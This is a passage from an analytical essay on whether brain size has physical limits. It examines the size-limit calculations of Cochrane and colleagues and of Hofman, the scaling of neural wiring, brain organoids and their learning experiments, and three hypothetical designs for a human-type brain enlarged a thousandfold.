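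They count more than 200 neuromodulators, expect researchers to find more, and think that modeling all their interactions is probably crucial. Most participants at a workshop they held in 2007 thought that a copy of a brain would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals in small parts of each cell. Two thought that less detail might be enough, and two thought that a copy might need to include the states of individual protein complexes, at least at first.

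The two sides therefore agree that neuromodulation affects thinking, but disagree about whether something else could do the same job. The slowness of the chemistry favours Sandberg and Bostrom, because slow processes are easy to imitate. They estimate that the about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds circulating in the body mostly change no faster than once a second, so simulating them would add little to the work of simulating neurons. Simulating short-term changes in a synapse's strength usually takes only one to three extra numbers per synapse.

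Thagard concedes that the brain might have evolved with purely electrical pathways, that little direct evidence ties high-level problem solving to particular transmitters, and that computers might become very intelligent in special areas by other means. Computers now understand language and solve complex problems without transmitters, though in 2002 he could point out that his laptop did neither. His doubts about whether a machine could have human feelings or consciousness are a separate matter. If intelligence is the range and difficulty of the problems a system can solve, chemical signals appear to be one way to provide useful functions, such as broadcasting a change of state or marking what is worth learning.

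Recent work on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* supports part of each view. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known nearly all of its wiring since the 1980s. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated its neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others responded. The responses differed from what the wiring diagram predicted. Some neurons influenced others they were not directly connected to, sometimes in less than a second, and many of these effects disappeared in mutants that could not release neuropeptides normally. In the same year Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez, William Schafer and colleagues matched the neurons that make each neuropeptide with those that carry its receptors, and found a dense network of neuropeptide signaling alongside the wired one.

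As Thagard argued, a map of synapses is not enough to explain what a nervous system does. But researchers could also measure and map the signals it leaves out, as Sandberg and Bostrom's approach requires. In the worm, a chemical can drift from neuron to neuron across much of the network, because the animal is about a millimetre long and most of its neurons lie close together in its head. No large brain can share this advantage. A small molecule diffuses 30 micrometres in half a second, which in a human brain takes it only to the nearest cells. A larger brain would need even more axons to carry the same kind of signal everywhere.

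## Two calculations of the largest useful human brain

Neurons, axons and blood vessels compete for space inside the skull, so together they might cap the useful size of a brain even if none does so alone. Few people have tried to calculate that cap. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* remarks that apparently nobody had asked, in broad terms, whether thermodynamics limits every intelligence made of neurons. Two calculations that writers still cite come close to an answer. In 1995 Peter Cochrane, Chris Winter and Andrew Hardwick concluded that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of its maximum. Michel Hofman estimated the peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present volume.

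### Intelligence as memory compared per second

Cochrane and colleagues treat the brain as a control system that compares the current state of the world with memories of past situations and chooses a response. They define its intelligence by how much memory it can compare in a given time and how fast information comes in from the senses. Each synapse counts as one element of memory, and the incoming signal must be able to reach all of them for a full comparison. They deliberately leave out whether the brain uses clever methods to choose its response.

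A signal spreads through the network in steps. If each element connects to I others, the signal can reach I elements in one step, I² in two and I³ in three. To reach all M elements, it needs

P = log(M) / log(I)

steps. More connections mean fewer steps, but connections take up room. The number of paths is I × M / 2 and the brain's volume grows in proportion to it, so the crossing time grows as the cube root. Cochrane and colleagues work through three brains with 10¹⁵ synapses each, assuming 2 milliseconds per synapse and a signal speed of 10 metres per second.

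| Brain | Connections per element | Steps | Width | Time at synapses (ms) | Crossing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 | 10 |
| Binary | 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 | 1 |
| Fully connected | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 m | 2 | 10,000 |

(Four steps of 2 milliseconds take 8 milliseconds, which the paper rounds up to 10.) The binary brain is tiny, but a signal has to pass through 50 synapses. In the fully connected brain, a signal passes through only one synapse but takes 10 seconds to reach it. Cochrane and colleagues regard a brain as well matched when a signal spends as much time travelling across it as passing through synapses, which happens at about 10,000 connections per neuron and a width of 10 centimetres. On this account, neurons have roughly 10,000 connections because that number suits the speed of their parts, not because intelligence itself requires it.

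### Thicker axons and more blood vessels

Cochrane and colleagues then ask what a larger brain would gain by using its extra volume to thicken its axons. Doubling the thickness of every axon quadruples the brain's volume and, in their calculation, doubles the signal speed. The brain becomes 1.59 times as wide, so a signal crosses it in 1.59 / 2 = 0.79 of the original time, which makes the brain only about 25% faster.

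Doubling an axon's thickness doubles its signal speed only if the axon has myelin. According to the paper, a voltage spreads twice as far along a myelinated axon with four times the volume, which at a given length means twice the thickness. In bare axons, speed grows with the square root of diameter, so doubling the thickness would raise speed by only 41%, and signals would take 12% longer to cross the enlarged brain. Even with myelin, the 25% gain is an overestimate, because axons must also lengthen to span a wider brain, which adds more volume. Wen and Chklovskii's formula includes this extra volume, and the gain disappears. Cochrane and colleagues are therefore right that thickening every axon is nearly useless.

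In their analysis of the blood supply, they imagine joining eight equal brains into one twice as wide. The new brain needs an extra artery to bring blood to its centre and an extra vein to take it away. Each carries eight times as much blood as the largest vessels in the original brains. If the blood flows no faster, the new vessels need eight times the cross-section. They are also twice as long, so their volume is sixteen times as large, while the brain's is only eight times as large. After several enlargements, the share of the brain that blood vessels take up roughly doubles each time the width doubles.

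Blood takes up about 7% of the human brain. Each doubling of the brain's width would double that share, so three doublings would raise it to about 57%. The brain would then have 512 times its present volume, but Cochrane and colleagues estimate that it would have only about 250 times as much working tissue. They consider this the tightest limit that cooling imposes. Blood pressure would not limit the brain's size, because friction in the vessels uses up at most 7.2 kilopascals however large the brain becomes, and the heart supplies about 13.

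The limit may be too strict. Blood usually flows faster in wider vessels, so the new arteries could be thinner than the model assumes. Hofman also gives the vessels' present share as 4%, and three doublings from there would bring it to only about a third. Even in the original model, heat alone is unlikely to matter until the brain reaches ten times its present diameter. Hofman cites this as ten times its present "size", but a brain ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume.

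The paper seems to misapply its own result when it combines blood vessels with thicker axons. It gives a gain of 15% at four times the present volume and a loss of 12% at eight times, because the vessels crowd out other tissue. But a brain of eight times the volume is only twice as wide, so by the paper's derivation its vessels should fill just 14% of it.

### Extra volume without extra memory

A deeper problem is that the calculation puts all the extra volume into thicker axons and none into extra memory, although the definition of intelligence counts the amount of memory compared. A brain that instead doubled in width and kept ordinary axons would hold eight times as much memory. Signals would take twice as long to cross it, so it could compare four times as much memory per second, or 3.7 times after allowing for the larger blood vessels.

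If both trends continued, the amount compared per second would peak at about 30 times the present amount, when the brain was about nine times as wide as ours. This calculation assumes that all the added memory is useful, so it is not a forecast. But it shows that the paper's definition does not lead to a maximum near human size.

The conclusion follows from a narrower measure that the paper also uses, the shortest time a brain needs to process a signal. A larger brain can hardly shorten that time, because added tissue lengthens every path. By this measure alone, a mouse would be more intelligent than a person. A real brain also doesn't compare each signal with everything it remembers, because its limited energy supply keeps most of its neurons quiet at any moment.

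### How much the optimum depends on the inputs

The best match at 10 centimetres also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. A sphere that wide holds about half a litre, little more than a third of the volume of a human brain. The assumed signal speed of 10 metres per second is much higher than the median of 3.9 measured in living people. At the measured speed, the crossing would take 26 milliseconds and no longer match the time taken by the synapses. The two times would be equal in a brain 4 centimetres wide with about 700 connections per element, which would mean that the human brain is already much too large.

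Slower neurons instead increase the calculated ideal size. A synapse may pass on its signal within 2 milliseconds, but the receiving neuron often needs longer to add up its inputs. With 10 milliseconds per step and the same 3.9 metres per second, the ideal width is 13 centimetres, close to that of a real brain. Changing this one uncertain input from 2 to 10 milliseconds increases the supposedly ideal volume more than thirtyfold.

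Matching the two times does not give the fastest brain. With the paper's original values, the time at synapses and the crossing time add up to 17.5 milliseconds for 10,000 connections, before rounding. The total is lowest, at about 14.6 milliseconds, with roughly 900 connections in a brain less than half as wide. The difference is small, and Cochrane and colleagues describe a broad plateau on which large changes in connections or speed make little difference to performance. This makes the best size hard to locate and gives little support to a precise maximum.

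The paper's own figures for the limit don't agree either. In its final conclusion, humans are within 10 to 20% of the maximum. In its graph of performance, they are 20 to 30% below the best value, which is reached at about twice the present brain volume. The summary gives a maximum effective diameter of 10 to 20 centimetres, and a sphere 20 centimetres across has three times the volume of a human brain.

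Cochrane and colleagues may have lowered the final figure because they expect a larger brain to suffer more damage when the head speeds up or stops suddenly, as happens to boxers. But they call this the least important of their constraints and do not calculate its effect. They also note that the Neanderthals' brain cavity was up to 20% larger than ours. The Neanderthals' extinction is weak evidence that a brain of that size is too big, since a species can die out for many reasons.

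### Where Hofman's 3,500 cubic centimetres comes from

Hofman (2001), in *Brain evolution in hominids*, argued that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. His 2014 review explains the calculation, which starts from measurements of monkeys, apes and humans. Across these species, the grey matter of the cortex grows as brain volume to the power 0.985, almost in direct proportion. The white matter beneath it grows faster, to the power 1.241. If these trends continued, white matter would make up about half of a 3,000 cubic centimetre brain and 65% of a 10,000 cubic centimetre one.

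The remaining volume, which Hofman calls subcortical, holds the cerebellum, the brainstem and the other parts outside the cortex. It grows with the brain at first, but white matter takes an ever larger share, so the subcortical volume peaks at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres and then shrinks. In a brain of about 8,750 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring would fill the entire space. Hofman treats the peak as the point of greatest processing capacity. He expects that primates with brains over 5 kilograms might be worse at integrating information, despite having more neurons in the cortex.

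So 3,500 cubic centimetres is the size beyond which the rest of the brain would shrink as the cortex kept growing. It does not measure how well such a brain would think. At that size, the subcortical parts would be larger than they are in humans. In curves rebuilt from Hofman's published values, they return to their human volume only when the brain reaches about 6,200 cubic centimetres. Such a brain would have more than four times our cortical grey matter and as much subcortical tissue as we have. That tissue would have to serve a much larger cortex, but it is hard to see why the whole brain should perform worse than ours.

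The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the subcortical volume is a small difference between two large numbers. At the peak, a 5% error in the predicted cortex would change the subcortical volume by more than 40%. Hofman gives the white matter exponent as 1.241 ± 0.020. If the rebuilt curves start from the same monkey brain of 100 cubic centimetres, the peak is at about 2,500 cubic centimetres with an exponent of 1.261 and at 5,400 with an exponent of 1.221.

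The trends also conflict with other figures in the same review. Hofman reports that the cerebellum takes up 10 to 15% of the brain in different orders of mammals, but at his peak all the subcortical parts together take up only 10%, so one of these two trends would have to fail before brains reached that peak. The white matter curve also gives a share of about 41% for a brain of human size, but Hofman puts the share at about 35% in humans, who have the largest brains in the data.

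### The opening beneath each fold

Hofman cites a similar estimate of 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice the human volume, from a 1984 study of cortical folding by John Prothero and John Sundsten. Larger mammalian brains fit more cortex into the skull by folding it. Every axon that runs between a fold and a distant region has to pass through the opening at the fold's base, which Prothero and Sundsten call the gyral window. More folding adds cortex but makes the folds narrower. In their model, the total area of these openings is largest at that volume. In bigger brains the cortex still expands, but axons have less room to enter and leave it, so its regions become less integrated and respond more slowly.

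The harm this would do depends on which axons need the space. Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimate in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* that the axons between different human cortical areas take up only about 3.7% of the boundary between grey and white matter. Short fibres between nearby parts of the cortex probably fill most of the rest. A brain with narrower openings could therefore keep its long-distance connections if it had fewer short ones, though losing those would also do some harm.

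### Whether a trend line can bound a redesigned brain

A trend line through living primates describes how the parts of their brains have enlarged together under natural selection and a shared plan of development. It may predict what the next primate with a larger brain would look like, but it cannot show that a different arrangement would fail. Someone who could alter development might enlarge the cerebellum separately, make the cortex less folded or divide it into several sheets. Hofman grants that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve, but he sees no path of small improvements within the existing body plan.

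The proportions of the brain's parts differ in other mammals. The fin whale's brain weighs about 7.1 kilograms, far above Hofman's limit for primates, and still has a cerebellum and a brainstem. The elephant's cerebellum is so large that it contains nearly all the brain's neurons. These animals are not more intelligent than people, but that cannot be because the cortex has left no room for the rest of the brain.

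The agreement between the three estimates of 2,800, about 2,800 and 3,500 cubic centimetres may be partly luck. The estimates are based on different mechanisms, and small changes in the inputs greatly change both Hofman's figure and the one from Cochrane and colleagues.

### Why each neuron reaches a smaller share of the others

Hofman's more general argument is about connections. If each of U units in a network has its own line to every other, the network needs U × (U − 1) lines, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the wiring. Braitenberg (2001), in *Brain Size and Number of Neurons*, calculates how much space such a network of neurons would need if its fibres were about 1 micrometre thick. A thousand neurons would fit into about a third of a cubic millimetre. The 10 million neurons he assumes for a mouse would need 350 cubic metres, and the 10 billion he assumes for a human would need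 350 cubic kilometres.

Larger brains connect each neuron to a smaller fraction of the others. Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, argued that this is unavoidable, because if the fraction stayed the same, wiring would use up much of any added volume and the longer axons would slow the brain's computations.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the fraction falls. *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling* (Changizi, 2001) finds that it is proportional to grey matter volume to the power −1/3, so ten times the grey matter reduces it to 46% of its former value. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* (Karbowski, 2003) uses a power of −0.8, which reduces it to 16%, and estimates that the fraction is about 170 times lower in humans than in rats. The difference comes mostly from the number of neurons. In Changizi's account,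 neurons are sparser in larger brains and have more synapses each, while in Karbowski's the number of neurons rises almost as fast as the volume. If a brain grew tenfold with the same density of neurons and the same number of synapses per neuron, the fraction would fall to a tenth.

A neuron with 10,000 synapses can connect directly to at most one in a million neurons in a brain of 10 billion, and one in ten million in a brain of 100 billion. It has the same number of synapses in both brains, but in the larger one more of its messages have to go through other neurons.

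Long-distance connections are already scarce in humans. Rosen and Halgren combined brain scans of 1,065 people with microscope counts of axons in the corpus callosum. They estimate that 2.4 billion axons run between cortical areas. This means that fewer than 22% of the neurons capable of sending an axon to another area do so, and fewer than 11% send one beyond a neighbouring area. Connecting every neuron to every neuron in other areas would take about 100 billion times as many axons.

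Repeating the estimate with a different fibre-tracing method gave even lower counts, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the true total is unlikely to be much higher, because the estimated axons already fill about 96% of the white matter in the cerebral hemispheres.

### Modules and short cuts

The formula that Cochrane and colleagues use suggests that these indirect routes need not be much longer in a larger brain, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. With 10,000 connections per element, reaching 10¹⁵ elements takes 3.75 steps and reaching ten times as many takes 4. The formula underestimates the number of steps, because it assumes that each step reaches only new elements, whereas neighbouring neurons often connect to the same cells. Karbowski cites an average separation between neurons that levels off at 10 or 11 steps in very large folded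 brains.

As brains get larger, the share of cortical areas that are directly connected falls much more slowly than the share of neurons that are. Karbowski estimates that an area connects directly to 30% of the others in a mouse and 8% in a human, although the human cortex has several thousand times the volume. Two areas are about two steps apart in either brain. Changizi likewise finds that the number of steps across the network stays at about two.

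Braitenberg describes a layout that would produce short routes with little wiring. A brain of N neurons is divided into √N compartments of √N neurons each, and every neuron in a compartment sends one long fibre to a different compartment. With 10 billion neurons, this gives 100,000 compartments, each about a millimetre across and directly connected to every other. The long fibres fill only about 350 cubic centimetres, compared with 350 cubic kilometres for full wiring. Braitenberg found the predicted volume compatible with the white matter of mice, monkeys and humans. The volume still grows as N to the power 1.5, so ten times as many neurons would need 32 times as much long-distance wiring. Each added neuron therefore requires more wiring than the one before, but this does not imply a size at which growth must stop.

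Real brains are less regular. *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex* (Finlay, 2016) describes how, in both mice and macaques, the chance of a connection falls exponentially with distance. Researchers often call such a network "small-world" because most links are short, but a few long ones keep any two points only a few steps apart.

The brain may not be a small-world network at every level. Markov (2013) found that 66% of the possible links between areas of the macaque cortex exist, far more than earlier studies had found, and judged this too dense for a small-world network. Karbowski had estimated 15% for the macaque, so his figures for links between areas are probably too low. But a link between two areas may consist of very few axons, so most pairs of areas can be directly connected even if most pairs of neurons are not.

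Large brains also divide more sharply into modules, groups of regions that connect more with each other than with the rest of the brain. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, used scans to map the wiring of 201 brains. Larger brains had denser and more compact modules, and communication between their regions lost more efficiency with distance. Human brains show a similar pattern. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, scanned 138 adults and found that larger brains had more connections within each hemisphere but barely more between the two. Sex did not explain the difference.

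Dividing the brain this way may bring benefits as well as costs. In *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020) cite simulations in which sparse networks stored more patterns, and others in which strongly modular networks remembered more sequences for longer. They propose that much of what distinguishes human thought came from enlarging a primate brain, which made its wiring sparser and more modular. They call many parts of this hypothesis speculative.

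Hänggi and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Ringo's team trained artificial networks resembling small and large brains to tell patterns apart. Cutting the links between the two halves harmed the small network more, which suggests that the large one had learned to do more of its processing within each half.

Dividing a brain into modules cannot fully make up for the lost connections. One region can send a result to another in a few steps, but a thin bundle of axons cannot carry all the information in that region. A larger brain of this kind would therefore gain least on problems that require detailed information from all its modules at once.

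### The estimates as an argument against enhancement

Critics of plans to raise human intelligence have used both calculations. Mind Matters' *Why Some Life Forms Are Smarter Than Others Is Still a Mystery* quotes the biochemist Michael Denton, who relies on Cochrane and colleagues and on Hofman to argue that the human brain may be nearly as intelligent as biology allows. The article concludes that if they are right, proposals to create superintelligent people within a decade through genetic engineering are doomed.

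The calculations do not support such a strong conclusion. Cochrane and colleagues argue that genetic engineering could not increase the brain's processing ability tenfold, because it would have to improve signal speed, synapses, pulse length, cooling and energy supply at once. This does not rule out much smaller improvements that would still matter. Their graph implies that the best brain would perform 25 to 43% better than ours, and Hofman's limit allows two to three times the present volume.

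A margin of two or three times is large, since our brains are three times the size of our early ancestors' brains. But reorganisation, language and culture also contributed to the difference in ability, so another tripling in size might not bring a comparable gain.

Among living people, brain volume is linked to test scores. If that link were causal and continued in larger brains, doubling the volume would add 29 to 40 IQ points, though the benefit might level off long before the volume doubled.

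A limit on size is also weak evidence about how much a brain could improve without growing. Volume accounts for less than 8% of the variation in intelligence among people, so most of the difference between an average person and an exceptional one has other causes. Genetic changes that gave more people the advantages some already have would not need to exceed any of these limits. Other limits might apply, but neither calculation estimates them.

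*Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022) suggests avoiding the wiring problem by adding artificial links between distant parts of the brain, because wires or electromagnetic signals need far less room than fast axons. The links would come into use a few at a time, so that the brain could adapt and any harm would show up while it was still small. Nobody has shown that a brain could make good use of such links. If it could, white matter would no longer have to expand as it does along Hofman's curve, and his figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres would not apply.

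## A human-type brain enlarged a thousandfold

Nobody has grown a brain of human size in a laboratory, let alone a larger one. Researchers can grow human neural tissue outside the body only as brain organoids, small lumps first grown from stem cells in 2013. According to The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age—but still have room to grow* (2026), organoids can now include most of the brain's supporting cells, and researchers can fuse organoids that imitate different regions. But they are still pea-sized, immature and inconsistent, mainly because they lack working blood vessels.

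### Why oxygen reaches only the outer layer

An organoid gets its oxygen by diffusion from the liquid around it, and each layer of cells uses some before the rest can move deeper. In a ball of tissue, the supply just reaches the centre when the radius is

R = √(6Dc / q)

Here D is the diffusion coefficient of oxygen, c is its concentration at the surface, and q is the amount each cubic metre of tissue uses per second. D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, and c is about 0.2 moles per cubic metre if the liquid is in contact with air. An adult human brain, which produces 14,300 watts per cubic metre, uses about 0.03 moles of oxygen per cubic metre per second. The largest radius is then 0.28 millimetres, so a ball more than about 0.6 millimetres across would not get enough oxygen at its centre.

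Observations agree with this rough calculation. *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms* reports that diffusion fails in organoids wider than 0.5 to 0.7 millimetres, and *Structure–Property–Function Relationships in Stimuli-Responsive Hydrogels for Brain Organoid Vascularization* puts the greatest useful depth at about 0.35 millimetres. Organoids can grow much wider than this, but their centres die. *An Efficient Organoid Cutting Method for Long-Term Culture and High-Throughput Analyses* reports organoids that reached 6 to 8 millimetres after four or five months. If only the outer 0.35 millimetres of a 7-millimetre ball stayed alive, 73% of its volume would be dead.

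### Artificial blood vessels

Qian (2026) explains in *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids* that adding the cells that line blood vessels does not solve the problem by itself. The cells form tubes, but many have dead ends, and no pump pushes liquid through them. Most are less than 5 micrometres wide, and halving a tube's width multiplies its resistance to flow by sixteen. The liquid also carries much less oxygen than blood because it contains no red blood cells.

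In early 2026, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, fused brain organoids with organoids made of vessel cells. Within weeks, hollow vessels had spread evenly through the tissue. Madeline Lancaster, who first developed brain organoids, called this a major step but said truly functional vessels were still a long way off, according to The Week's *Growing a brain in the lab*. The next task is to connect such vessels to a pump, but *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury* notes that vessel networks in organoids still form at random and that nobody can yet join them reliably to an outside circulation.

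Other methods work without vessels. Qian describes organoids cut into slices half a millimetre thick, which kept producing neurons for at least 150 days as long as researchers trimmed them every month. A human brain spread to that thickness would cover 2.6 square metres. Engineers have also reduced cell death in brain tissue by pumping liquid through channels in soft materials around it. In other tissues, printed channels have carried a steady flow through pieces several centimetres wide. Even if this worked as well for neurons, a brain more than a metre across would be far larger than anything engineers have kept alive this way.

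### The largest organoids so far

In 2025, Annie Kathuria's team at Johns Hopkins University made a brain organoid by fusing tissue from several brain regions with early blood vessels. SciTechDaily's *This Tiny Brain Grown in a Lab Could Revolutionize Mental Health Research* (2025) reports that the organoid had 6 to 7 million neurons and coordinated electrical activity across its regions. Its cell types resembled those of a 40-day-old human fetus. A brain with a thousand times as many neurons as ours would have about 13 million times as many as this organoid.

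So far, the best way to supply an organoid with blood is to put it inside an animal, whose vessels then grow into it. In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford reported doing this in mice genetically altered to grow almost no cortex. They placed four organoids of about 100,000 neurons each in the empty space. Cottier reports in *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds* that the tissue grew to about 4 million neurons within months and sent axons as far as the spinal cord. Scans showed coordinated activity across the human tissue.

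The human tissue in the mice's brains did not form the layers of a normal cortex, and after six months it was about as mature as the brain of a six-month-old fetus. Pașca told Live Science that the mice had shown no new abilities (*Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*). Human neurons mature about 20 times more slowly than rodent neurons, even inside a rodent, so a very large brain made of human cells would probably take years to develop, however well machines fed it.

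### What neurons in a dish can learn

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained much smaller pieces of tissue. They connected 16 mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The pole falls unless the cart keeps moving to balance it. A computer turned the pole's angle into pulses for two neurons, and the firing of two others determined how hard to push the cart. When recent attempts went worse than earlier ones, the computer stimulated a few other neurons. In some sessions it chose them at random, while in others an algorithm favoured pairs whose stimulation had previously led to better results.

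In this early version of the study, the organoids balanced the pole well in 22.8% of sessions when the algorithm chose the neurons and in 4.4% when the choice was random. In the published version, the figures are 46% and 4.5% (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). The tissue changed, but software outside it selected which changes to encourage. Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that the improvement disappeared after about 45 minutes of rest.

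Such experiments need careful controls, because in one study cited by Robbins and colleagues, even a lifeless gel connected to the video game Pong seemed to learn. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, therefore included a test with the usual liquid but no neurons, and found no learning. They also used 26 cultures of neurons to steer a simulated animal towards food on a grid of 36 squares. An electrical signal indicated whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or in one of the other two directions (right or behind). The team tried about 1,300 ways of delivering the signals over 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently led to learning.

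With the best settings, the cultures scored 18 to 25% higher than a standard learning program after the same 150 moves. Programs of this kind usually need many more moves to learn well. The result suggests that neurons can learn from little experience, but it does not show that they would still be ahead after longer training.

None of these studies tests whether a larger piece of tissue is more intelligent. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes* describes a culture of about 800,000 cells that played Pong and a later one of about 200,000 that played Doom, a more complicated game. The interface between the cells and the computer had also changed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

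In the closest thing to a test of size, researchers turned the touch of Braille letters into electrical pulses for human brain organoids about a millimetre wide, and software tried to identify each letter from the response. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, gives an accuracy of 61% with one organoid and 83% with three. The organoids had no training, so the software did all the learning. According to *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), the reason for the improvement is unknown. Three noisy responses to the same letter would give the software more information than one, even if the organoids together did nothing that one could not do alone.

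### A brain of 1.3 cubic metres

Any claim about a much larger brain is therefore an extrapolation. Suppose engineers solved the problems of growth and blood supply and built a ball of human-type tissue with the volume of a thousand 1.3-litre human brains. The table assumes that its neurons and axons are the same as in humans and that each neuron uses the same amount of energy.

| | Human brain | Enlarged brain |
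|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.3 litres | 1.3 cubic metres |
| Width as a ball | 13.5 cm | 1.35 m |
| Neurons, if packed as in humans | 86 billion | 86 trillion |
| Crossing time at 3.9 m/s | 35 ms | 350 ms |
| Crossing time at 50 m/s | 2.7 ms | 27 ms |
| Power | 20 watts | 20 kilowatts |
| Sugar per day | 111 grams | 111 kilograms |

The speed of 3.9 metres per second is the median that Lemaréchal and colleagues measured in patients. The faster speed is an estimate for axons 9 micrometres thick, among the thickest found in human white matter. It is based on nerve fibres of similar thickness in the limbs of cats. The fastest axons recorded in the cortex of monkeys conduct at only 27 metres per second, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. At that speed, a signal would take 50 milliseconds to cross the enlarged brain.

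The enlarged brain would use about 20 kilowatts, as much as ten electric kettles, which would be easy to supply but harder to deliver to every cell. A human brain receives about 0.75 litres of blood a minute, so the enlarged brain would need about 12.5 litres a second. At that rate, the blood would warm by less than half a degree as it carried away the heat, so any circulation that delivered enough oxygen would also provide enough cooling. A liquid without red blood cells would have to flow at more than 200 litres a second to deliver enough oxygen, even if the tissue used all the oxygen in it.

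Pumps could feed the tissue at many points to limit how much of its volume large vessels take up. The clusters of cells that release neuromodulators would have to multiply along with the rest of the brain. The calculations below leave out any extra space for vessels.

### How much of the volume would be wiring

The neuron count in the table is too high for a brain that grows the way mammal brains have. If white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.23, a thousand times as much grey matter needs

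1,000^1.23 ≈ 4,900

times as much white matter. Each litre of grey matter would then have about five times as much white matter as in humans. If white matter makes up 35% of a human brain and grey matter the rest, the whole would fill about 3.1 cubic metres and measure 1.8 metres across. To fit into 1.3 cubic metres, the brain could have only about 480 times our grey matter, and white matter would take up 69% of it. This extends a trend far beyond the largest living brains, where it may not hold.

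Even this allowance leaves the axons as slow as ours. To keep every delay at its human value, each axon would have to be ten times as thick as well as ten times as long, and would take up a thousand times the volume. With a thousand times as many axons, the total volume of the wiring would grow by

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

while the brain was supposed to grow only a thousandfold. A million times the white matter of one human brain is about 455 cubic metres. As a ball, it would be 9.5 metres across, seven times as wide as the brain it was meant to fit inside. The axons would then have to become longer and thicker again to reach across it.

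By Wen and Chklovskii's formula, if every neuron had a long axon, no axon thickness could keep the delay near 20 milliseconds. With a thousand times as many neurons, the shortest possible delay would be about 630 milliseconds. These figures are rough, but even if they were off by a factor of a few, the delay would still be far above 20 milliseconds. It could stay near 20 only if fast long-distance axons were limited to about one neuron in a thousand.

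A designer would therefore have to choose which signals travel far and which of those travel fast. The table compares three arrangements in a volume of about 1.3 cubic metres. All its numbers are extrapolated from human tissue.

| | Evenly connected | Linked modules | Slow whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter compared with a human brain | 240 times | 1,000 times | 480 times |
| Largest part that works at human speed | Small patches of cortex | A module of human size | A region of about human size |
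| Capacity of long-distance links | Very high | Low | High |
| Ten exchanges across the full width | 3.8 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The last row adds 27 milliseconds to each exchange for neurons to respond, using the value from the epilepsy patients. The same ten exchanges would take about 0.6 seconds in a human brain.

### One evenly connected brain

In the first design, each patch of cortex has as many long axons per neuron as human cortex does, and these axons spread evenly through the whole brain. They would be about ten times as long as in humans, so each neuron would need ten times as much white matter. A brain of 1.3 cubic metres would then have room for only about 240 times our grey matter. A brain with a thousand times our grey matter would take up almost 10 cubic metres.

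The advantage would be that every part of the brain was closely connected to every other. A person who knows both medicine and geology may notice that a method from one solves a problem in the other. This brain could perhaps do the same across hundreds of fields, with the details of each equally available to all the others. A group of specialists has to put its knowledge into words first, and may never discuss the two facts that need to be combined.

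Even so, a neuron with 10,000 synapses could connect directly to at most one in two billion of the others, so most pairs would still communicate through several intermediate cells.

Tasks that use several areas in quick succession would slow down the most. Two random points in the ball are about 70 centimetres apart, so a signal between them would take about 180 milliseconds, and the receiving neurons would take another 27. If recognising a face takes five such steps, it would take about a second. Catching a ball or following a fast conversation might be impossible. These delays would occur even when a problem needed only a small part of the brain's knowledge, so the design would be hard to recommend unless most of its problems needed all of that knowledge at once.

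### A thousand human-sized modules

The second design connects a thousand modules, each a brain of human size, with relatively few fast fibres. If these fibres were 9 micrometres thick, including myelin, averaged 70 centimetres in length and added 5% to the total volume, there would be room for about 1.5 billion of them. Each module could send out about 1.5 million, or about 1,500 to every other module. A signal would take 27 milliseconds to travel along the longest fibre, about as long as a typical crossing between the two halves of a human brain.

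Such links would be fast, but there would be few of them. Two entire brains would be connected by about as many axons as Rosen and Halgren estimate connect two single areas in opposite halves of the human brain. Ordinary fibres 1.2 micrometres thick would provide over 50 times as many links in the same space, but signals would take 350 milliseconds to travel along the longest ones.

The links would have a large capacity, though, compared with speech, which carries a few tens of bits per second. If each fibre carried only one bit per second, a module could send 1,500 bits per second to each of the others simultaneously, whereas only one person can usefully speak at once in a meeting of a thousand. The modules would need no common language, but they would have to learn what each other's signals meant, and nobody has shown that human-sized brains could learn this.

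The design would do best on work that can be split into parts. Each of the thousand modules could try a different route to a proof, and a promising step found by one would reach the others almost immediately. The modules could also each monitor a different patient or instrument and compare observations. A single module could react to danger as fast as a person does, without waiting for the rest.

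The weakness of this modular design is that no module would be larger than a human brain. A theory too complicated for any person to understand might also be too complicated for each module, and 1,500 fibres between two modules might not be enough to let them understand it together. In that case, the brain would be more like a well-run research institute than a greater mind. The modules might also repeat each other's mistakes if they had all learned from the same experience, whereas people in a group usually have different backgrounds. A designer could train the modules differently, but they would then find it harder to understand each other.

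How much this design could achieve beyond a group of people depends on whether hard problems can be divided into parts that one person can handle. Many can, since large teams have built aircraft that no member fully understands. But a deep new idea often seems to come from one person who has all the relevant facts in mind.

### A whole that takes seconds to agree

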